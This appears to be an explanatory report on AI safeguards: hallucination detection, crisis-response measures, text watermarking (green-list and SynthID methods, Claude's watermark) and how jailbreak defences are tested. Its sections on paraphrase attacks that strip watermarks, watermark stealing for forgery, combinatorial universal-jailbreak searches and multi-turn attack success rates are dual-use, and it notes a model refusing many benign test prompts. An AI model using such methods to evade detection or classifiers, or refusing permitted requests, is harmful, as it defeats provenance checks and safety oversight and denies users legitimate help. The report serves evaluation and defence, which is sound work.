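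The direction may be associated with errors without causing them. The researchers also changed only one layer at one position, and they acknowledge that a different form of steering might work. The steering corrected none of the models' roughly 2,400 wrong answers. Even a random disturbance might have corrected a few, so the steering may have been badly calibrated. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a direction useful for detection will also repair errors, but weak evidence that no steering method can.

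A detector can flag "1932" as a likely error, but it does not provide the correct date, 1934. Taking the most common of the ten sampled answers would not help either, because that answer is 1932. The service has to get the correct date another way. Sometimes the model gives it when the question is rephrased, but the service then has to decide which of the two answers to trust.

Retrieval supplies information the model lacks. The service searches a collection of documents and places relevant passages in the context window, and the model answers from them. Software can then split the answer into claims and check whether a passage implies each one, using the same kind of model that groups answers for semantic entropy. If the answer gives the wrong year and a passage gives 1934, the software can use the passage to detect the error and correct it. This method fails when no document covers the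 question or when the document is wrong, and retrieved text can also contain a prompt injection.

If no correction is available, the service can abstain by withholding the answer or telling the user that it is unsure. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a detector with an AUROC of roughly 0.76 flags 150 of the wrong answers along with 105 correct ones. If the service withholds all the flagged answers, it answers 745 questions and gets 150 wrong. Its error rate falls from 30% to about 20%, but users lose 105 correct answers.

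Abstaining is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds B/(B + H), where H is the harm from a wrong answer and B is the benefit of a right one. This threshold is 50% if H and B are equal, as they might be for a pub quiz, and 5% if H is 19 times B, as it might be for a drug dose. The operator first has to convert the detector's score into a probability by testing it on questions with known answers, because an entropy of 0.80 does not correspond to any particular chance of error.

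### Signs of risk that build up over a conversation

Models can also recognise that a user is in crisis but fail to respond adequately. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports on a study in which the company Scale AI tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 35% of test conversations, the models correctly identified distress but did not refer the user to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The problem was worst in conversations with several turns.

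An explicit statement of suicidal intent is fairly easy to detect. Other signs appear gradually. A user might mention a lost job in one message and ask for help with a farewell letter many messages later. A delusion can start as curiosity about an idea and grow until the user sees hidden messages everywhere. Dependence shows in a pattern of behaviour, such as giving up friends or obligations to spend time with the chatbot. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the models they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

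A detector therefore has to consider the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI now tests models on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. It also describes a safeguard for GPT-6 Astra, called "safety context", that combines warning signs from several conversations.

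### What a service does after a flag

A service can respond to signs of distress by changing which model answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began routing conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought before they reply. The user still gets an answer, and the service uses the slower model only where it seems necessary.

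A service can also show crisis resources beside the reply. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic uses classifiers to detect signs of crisis and offer support in real time.

Involving another person is more intrusive. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult nominate someone for OpenAI to alert. ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and any alert they send excludes the transcript. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find the feature difficult to set up.

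OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) extends these alerts to eating disorders. The company places users in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals behind the estimate, including stated age, account age and times of use. A child misclassified as an adult goes without these protections, and an adult misclassified as a minor has to verify their age to remove the restrictions.

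### Why the threshold differs from one for weapons

Blocking a weapons request helps unless the request was flagged by mistake, but refusing to talk to a user in distress can do harm even when the system has correctly detected the risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died by suicide. Ending the conversation would have cut off the only outlet she was using, but continuing it without involving anyone else did not prevent her death.

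Each response therefore needs its own threshold. If a response brings gain G to a person at risk and imposes cost C on a person who is not, it is justified when the probability of risk p satisfies

p > C / (C + G)

provided that G is positive. With invented values, showing a hotline number might have C = 1 and G = 99, which gives a threshold of 1%. Alerting a parent might have C = 50 and G = 150, which gives 25%. The gain from an alert also varies, because it could endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive.

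If ending the conversation leaves the person worse off, G is negative and no probability of risk justifies ending it. Researchers disagree about whether ending it does leave the person worse off. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* raises the possibility that a system that cannot ensure anyone's safety acts more responsibly by stopping and firmly directing the user to a person or crisis service. It calls for more research on which approach reduces risk.

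### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common such conversations are. It also reports how often two versions of GPT-5, from August and October 2025, followed the company's guidelines in deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Concern | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
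| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The 0.15% for suicide covers users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent. Engadget puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which makes this 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same rate would mean more than 1.5 million. OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

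As with weapons requests, most alarms will be false when real cases are this rare. Even a detector that caught every message about suicide or self-harm would raise about 20 false alarms for each true one if it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases. That is reasonable for showing a hotline number, but alerting someone's family requires much stronger evidence.

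Automated graders assign the compliance scores by applying OpenAI's own guidelines. Clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect score would not mean that every expert approved. More recently, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cited OpenAI's report that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts, covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. Models tested on it still struggle to ask for the right context and judge urgency, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*.

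### Independent tests

Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. In results from August 2026, the newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the situation as a practical task, for example by helping with creative writing that appeared to be about the user's own suicide.

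Transluce also compared consumer chatbots with the same companies' models accessed through developer interfaces. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the consumer products were not generally safer. This suggests that most of the improvement came from training, not from deployment defences. The comparison used simulated conversations, so it does not measure the value of alerting a parent or friend.

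*ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT before and after its teen version launched in August 2026. On 201 prompts that psychiatrists had identified as warranting a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch, and the share that offered any professional or medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. The share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that did not warrant them, which could teach teenagers to ignore such referrals. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen version may not be responsible for all these differences.

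Parental alerts performed worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, for up to an hour each, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Two accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced four alerts, one of them three hours late and another three days late. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how severe a message is. Four alerts are too few to confirm this, but the failures show that the absence of an alert does not mean a child is safe.

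For seven days, the testers also wrote as young adolescents from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over about 1,000 prompts, they mentioned middle school and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

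## Watermarks in generated text and media

A provider can still help people find out where a text or image came from after it has left the service. A teacher might want to know whether a student wrote an essay, or a newsroom might want to know whether a photograph shows a real event.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and detection without a mark

A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in the content itself, so copying the content also copies the watermark. The signal is hidden in the choice of words in text and in slight changes to the pixels in an image.

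Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. Image files that Claude produces carry a note recording that Claude made or processed them, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers also use, and has a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify. A forger would need Anthropic's signing key to make a valid signature. However, the note is easily lost through format conversion, re-saving and screenshots, among other things, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

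Software such as Pangram tries to detect machine writing without a watermark, by looking for signs such as phrases that models overuse. This can work on text from any model, but some people naturally write that way. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that several detectors of the time were biased against non-native English writers. With a watermark, by contrast, the developer controls the randomness and can therefore calculate how often unmarked text would trigger the detector by chance.

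### The green-list watermark

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a watermark that acts during sampling. The software repeats four steps for every token.

1. It computes a hash of the previous token, which is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the hash to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
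3. It adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and samples a token as usual.

The lists change with the previous token, so the method does not favour the same words throughout. A detector that can reproduce the lists needs neither the model nor the prompt. It counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds what one would expect from a writer who ignored the lists.

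With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If a text of that length has 130, then z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. Under the normal approximation, unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 cases.

In tests on a small language model with δ = 2, marked texts of 200 tokens contained about 160 green tokens on average. A threshold of z = 4 detected 98.4% of them. In theory, this threshold wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. If schools and publishers checked 10 million human-written texts, that rate would produce 300 false accusations. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) recounts that OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 to explain why it had not released a text watermark it had built. The theoretical rate assumes that the tokens are independent. A person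 who repeats one phrase many times may repeat the same green token, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Why short or predictable texts carry little signal

If 65% of a text's tokens are green, the formula reduces to z = 0.3√T, so longer texts give stronger evidence.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of this score for unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
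| 40 | 26 | 1.90 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.00 | 1 in 1 billion |

Watermarked text has a lower share of green tokens when it is predictable. Setting δ to 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4, before the software rescales the probabilities. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word has a probability of 99%, the green word's probability rises only from 1% to 7%. A text with 55% green tokens needs 1,600 tokens to reach z = 4. Many of the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect were passages the model had memorised or templates such as lists of dates and times. Computer code also often leaves little choice of words.

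### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this within a single response. It uses *m* secret keys and chooses each token by a tournament, described in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026).

1. The software draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear several times.
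2. In each round, it hashes that round's key together with the preceding few tokens and the candidate, which gives every candidate a value of 0 or 1.
3. It pairs the candidates. A 1 beats a 0, and chance decides ties.
4. After *m* rounds, the remaining candidate becomes the next token.

The detector recomputes these values with the keys and averages them over the text. The average is about ½ for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

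A tournament with one round and two words shows why the method need not favour any word overall. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of p and "overcast" the rest. If only "grey" has the value 1, it wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)². If only "overcast" has the value 1, "grey" wins with a chance of p². If the values are equal, its chance remains p. The two unequal cases each occur a quarter of the time, so the average is

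¼ · [1 − (1 − p)²] + ¼ · p² + ½ · p = p

The key influences the choice in each context, but over many contexts "grey" is as common as without the watermark. The winner's value averages ½ + p(1 − p)/2, where p is the probability of one of the two words. This is 0.625 when the words are equally likely and only 0.505 when one has a probability of 99%, so predictable text is hard to mark with this method too.

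This protection has limits. Nemecek and colleagues note that answers to the same prompt become more alike if the key stays the same. SynthID-Text also has a setting that strengthens the signal but changes the probabilities.

Google tested the watermark by giving some Gemini users watermarked responses. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unmarked text. Human raters who compared the two side by side found no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that typical users don't notice the watermark, but Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results, which could hide a drop in quality on one kind of task.

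Watermarking is most likely to reduce quality in code. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed. On code, it reduced one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection was close to chance.

### Claude's watermark

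Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows the starting digit can check whether the players used pi. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect quality or add hidden characters, and that it isn't applied where only one word would be correct.

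Users can't turn the watermark off. Anthropic has since extended it to older models, but on six of them it may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature. In early December 2026, the detector was available only to approved organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers and some businesses.

A positive result means that Claude probably processed the text, not necessarily that it wrote it. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. If it translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even when a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications teams whose own press releases could carry an AI signature.

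Anthropic also says that the mark contains nothing about the user. Nemecek and colleagues object that outsiders cannot confirm this. A company that gave each customer a different key could identify the source of a text by testing which key matched, without adding anything to the text. Nemecek and colleagues do not allege that Anthropic does this, but they argue that only an independent audit of its keys could show whether it does.

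Desyatirikov tried to detect the watermark without a key by having Claude Fable 5.1 write a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. An active watermark should make the choice depend consistently on the digits just before it. The share of answers naming the fruit the model usually chose varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

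Anthropic then added watermarks to the two other models, which allowed a better test. On the same prompts, the variation in Claude Sonnet 5's choices rose from 12 to 47 points, in nearly the same pattern as Fable's and without any refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such shift, which remains unexplained. An unmarked open-weight model also varied by 59 points, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation, and the change in Sonnet 5 is the strongest evidence for it.

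### Editing, translation and forgery

Editing weakens a watermark gradually. Suppose edits disturb 80 of the 200 tokens in the earlier example, counting both the changed tokens and those whose lists changed as a result. About half of those 80 will be green by chance, and 65% of the other 120 will still be green. The total therefore falls from 130 to 118, and z falls from 4.24 to 2.55. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same proportion of edits would leave z at 5.7, well above the threshold.

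Nemecek and colleagues' review finds that watermarks of this type largely survive light edits but are much harder to detect after paraphrasing or translation. Published tests contradict both the critics who, after Anthropic's announcement, called the watermark trivial to remove and those who called it inescapable. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

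A forger adds a watermark to text that should not have one, perhaps to discredit its author. The forger must first learn the hidden lists of tokens that the watermark favours, which researchers call watermark stealing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could infer these lists by studying enough marked text. Making each list depend on several previous tokens makes this much harder, but in the simplest design, one edited word then disturbs the lists for several later tokens. They proposed a more complex rule to avoid this trade-off, and suggested switching among several keys. Even without forgery, a detector's owner should treat a mark as weak evidence against a person, since a genuine mark can come from an innocent translation.

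### Whether a strong watermark is possible

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the content significantly worse. They prove that no such watermark exists if two assumptions hold.

1. The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a reasonable number of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

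A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small fraction of all possible good answers. If an attacker makes enough changes that preserve quality, the text becomes almost a random choice from all the good answers, so the detector probably won't flag it. This argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, and the attacker needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that produced the marked text.

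The researchers tested this on three text watermarks applied to Llama 2. Average z scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to detect the watermarks even at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the successfully altered ones.

The first assumption is easy to accept, because language models can grade text and are getting better at it. The second is harder to verify. It fails if a question has only one good answer, but such an answer can't be watermarked either, because a watermark requires a choice of words. It could also fail for a long, tightly argued document, where many small changes might never lead to a different but equally good argument. The result is also limited because the altered text only has to be as good as the original and may have a different meaning. That is enough for a student who wants a good mark, but not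 for someone who needs to keep a particular statement word for word.

The proof does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only specified kinds of change. These can still identify text that people copy unaltered, make cheating less convenient and help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data.

### Which harms a mark reduces

Watermarks work best against undisclosed AI text from people who make little effort to hide its origin, such as a student who pastes in a whole generated essay. They can also help against impersonation if a platform checks images and recordings for marks before showing them. They offer little protection against a message from someone posing as a relative, because the text is usually too short for reliable detection and the recipient has no detector. A fraudster can also paraphrase the text or use an open-weight model that omits the mark. A missing mark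 is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote something, and readers who treated it as proof would find unmarked fakes more convincing.

A watermark like Claude's points to the company's models, not to a particular user. If a provider found its watermark in the messages of a fraud campaign, it would have reason to search its logs for the account responsible, provided it had kept them.

A watermark does not reduce harm that comes from the content itself, such as usable instructions for a weapon or wrong medical advice.

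### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, the duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of older systems until December 2, 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers them too. Standard editing aids and systems that don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

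Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by August. The Code exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, which makes statistical sense because shorter texts often carry too little signal for a reliable test. The Act has no such exemption.

The Act requires marking methods to be effective, robust and reliable only as far as this is technically feasible. This qualification matters because it might be impossible to make marks that nobody could remove. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) accepts the impossibility result and proposes that providers obtain a certificate before release, issue signed detector reports and recalibrate their detectors afterwards, without claiming that a mark resists every attack.

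## How defences are tested

A watermark's developer can calculate in advance how often unmarked text will trigger the detector by chance, but nobody can calculate how often attackers will get past a classifier, because that depends on who they are, how long they try and what they learn as they go. Testers therefore have to attack the defence and count how many attacks succeed. The result depends heavily on how they set up the test.

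### What a test has to fix

Testers have to decide what counts as harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the defences of leading models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Half of its 360 test requests ask for technical details with little or no legitimate use. This half excludes requests that are harmful only because of a stated purpose, since an attacker could leave out the purpose and the request would look innocent. Two outside experts rated each request and partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

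Test results also depend on what the attacker knows about the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. Some attackers have the model's weights and can read its activations, some can see the probabilities of its next tokens, and some see only its finished answers, as most users of a commercial chatbot do. A success rate means little unless the tester also reports how many tries, how many working hours and how much computing power the attacker had.

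Testers should compare defences at the same false positive rate. Suppose filter A blocks 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, while filter B blocks 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. If filter A's operator raised its threshold until it blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests, it might block only 70% of attacks. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain.

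The answers are hard to grade. Searching them for stock refusal phrases is easy but unreliable, as the tests of SafeDecoding showed. Timm and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 0 to 1 on three points: how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. They counted an attack as successful if the first two scores each reached 0.75 and the third reached 0.5. When they compared this grader with human labels for 600 answers, it had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The grader did not check whether the instructions in an answer would work.

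### Four kinds of test

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts, so tests are easy to repeat and results are easy to compare. MLCommons, an industry consortium, rated 39 models with and without jailbreaks, and all of them did worse with jailbreaks. The FORTRESS benchmark from Scale Labs has one score for harmful answers and another for needless refusals, so a model cannot do well on both by refusing everything. Scale Labs keeps some of the prompts private because developers can tune a defence to prompts they have seen. However, fixed prompts, including private ones, do not adapt to the defence as a real attacker would.

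An adaptive attack responds to the defence being tested. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues fully or substantially broke all twelve published defences they tested, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks take much more work than fixed ones, and a tester who designs a separate attack for each defence cannot rank the defences fairly.

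Paid expert red-teaming draws on human ingenuity, which Nasr and colleagues still consider more effective than automated methods. The results depend on who takes part and how much they can earn. Anthropic, for example, offered rewards for breaking its classifiers. A defence that 200 people fail to break may still be weak, because the most skilled of them may have spent only an afternoon trying.

Production measurements are the best source for the false positive rate, because they use the actual mix of requests from real users, but they are a poor way to find misses. In the earlier example, a service has 10 harmful exchanges in every million and its classifier catches 95% of them, so on average it misses one harmful exchange in every two million exchanges. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding one. Reports from outsiders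 can help to find more of these misses. Anthropic, for instance, invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

The companies keep much of this evidence private. Gray Swan (2026), a security firm that also tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. It pays for the public tests itself and lets others examine the data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's model did badly even though the company had helped to develop 12 of the benchmarks.

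### Single messages and whole conversations

Many benchmarks send one message and grade the reply, but an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or build up to it gradually. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, tested both kinds of attack in a study published in May 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the company sent about 30,000 single prompts to 15 models from five developers and ran nearly 7,000 attacks in more than 1,400 multi-turn conversations.

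| Model | Attack success, single message | Attack success, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | About 3% | Nearly 25% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |

The models rank differently on the two tests. Claude and GPT-5.4 did better than Nova 2 Lite on single messages, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models in longer conversations. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

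All three Nova models did better in the conversations than in the other test, so conversations are not simply the harder test. Giving attackers more tries at the same requests could not have improved any model's results. The two sets of attacks must have differed in other ways, or the Nova models may become more cautious as a conversation goes on. Neither test can therefore replace the other.

A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Attacks over several turns succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the highest rate in the study, when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the rate. The study also covered much milder harms than weapons. The leading categories in its single-message test were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so its figures provide little evidence of how well the same models withhold dangerous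 knowledge.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI focused on severe harms and reusable attacks. On its July 2026 leaderboard, a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the team tested 1,000 random ones and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, the team tested them in three rounds. A combination that worked on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain went on to a second round of 24. If it worked on at least half of those, the team ran it on all 72.

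| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, but has to pay for enough tests to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These estimates exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

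For the two models on which the team found no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard gives a cost of more than $14,200. This is a statistical lower bound, not the amount the team spent. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searched in the same way would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. The bound is the same for both models and for biology on the two weaker models, which suggests that it mainly reflects the size of the search rather than the strength of any particular defence.

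The grader probably made the weaker models look more resistant to jailbreaks than they are. If it missed 23.6% of successes evenly across requests, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to get a measured success rate of 75%. The grader's miss rate for the stronger models is unknown because the human labellers found no successful jailbreaks in the 200 answers they checked from slightly older Anthropic and OpenAI models.

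The gap between the two pairs of models is still far too large for grading errors to explain. Developers also appear able to change it. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other domains. Timm and colleagues call their test a minimal standard, because other companies already use publicly described defences against these attacks. Failing it is strong evidence of poor protection, but a model that passes may still be poorly protected.

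### What a failed search proves

Suppose each random combination has a probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in 1,000 independent tries is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.30%

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If *n* tries all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fewer than about 0.3% of the random combinations should therefore be universal jailbreaks, which could still be as many as about 300,000 out of 100 million.

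The bound applies only to random draws from that collection. Of the random attacks on Grok 4.5, 6.3% were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Another expert, or components outside the collection, could change the rate. The search also excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. This made it closer to a fixed benchmark than an adaptive attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have in fact found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

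The rule of three also fails for a tester who chooses each attack in light of the last result and stops when it seems sensible. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method for such cases that treats each test as a bet against the developer's claim. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every test by

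(probability of the result if the defence is weak) / (probability of the result if the claim is true)

Suppose a developer claims that its defence stops at least 95% of attacks in every category, and the tester bets that in some category it stops only 80%. The tester keeps a score that starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each failed attack multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. The tester can reject the claim once the score reaches 20. After three successes and five failures, the score is 4³ × 0.84⁵, or about 27, so the tester can reject the claim. The chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim is at most 5%, however the tester chose the attacks and decided when to stop.

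Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies a system only if the tester's strategy would eventually find a weakness if one exists. Even then, the certificate covers only weaknesses that affect more than a chosen share of inputs. It may not cover a jailbreak that is one prompt among billions, and attackers will look for such prompts.

### Can any filter be robust?

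Many researchers doubt that a filter can ever be robust, because published defences have repeatedly failed.

1. A useful filter has to let through an enormous variety of harmless text.
2. A capable model can understand a harmful request in more disguises than the filter can recognise.
3. An attacker can try repeatedly and learn from each refusal.
4. One success is enough, because the attacker can reuse it or share it.
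5. Therefore a sufficiently persistent attacker will get past any filter.

The first premise holds for any general-purpose product. A train-times service could block all other requests, but few people would want a general assistant with that rule.

The second claim is about the gap between the model and its filter, which developers can narrow. A probe, for example, can use some of the model's own processing of a request. Checking the answer with a classifier also helps, because the attacker needs usable instructions, which are harder to disguise than a request. Disguising the answer as well can make the model less capable, though the best recent jailbreaks reduce its capability very little.

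The third premise holds for an attacker who has a private copy of the defence, but on a commercial service the provider can limit the number of tries, ban accounts and change the filter during the attack. The fourth holds when one answer is enough to cause harm, but a long project needs many answers over weeks. Sharing a jailbreak also gives the developer a chance to find and block it.

Even so, few developers reject the conclusion. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible, but that the company's classifiers make jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find and its other defences still apply when one succeeds. The question then is whether an attacker will find a jailbreak in time, rather than whether one exists.

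A simple model shows how much that can matter. Suppose each try has a probability *s* of success, and each failed try has a probability *d* of getting the account banned. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban is

s / [s + (1 − s) · d]

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (*s*) and a 1% chance of getting the account banned (*d*), an attacker who keeps trying has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without detection, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. An attacker who can open ten accounts, and use each until it is banned, has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Detection therefore protects best when new accounts are hard to get.

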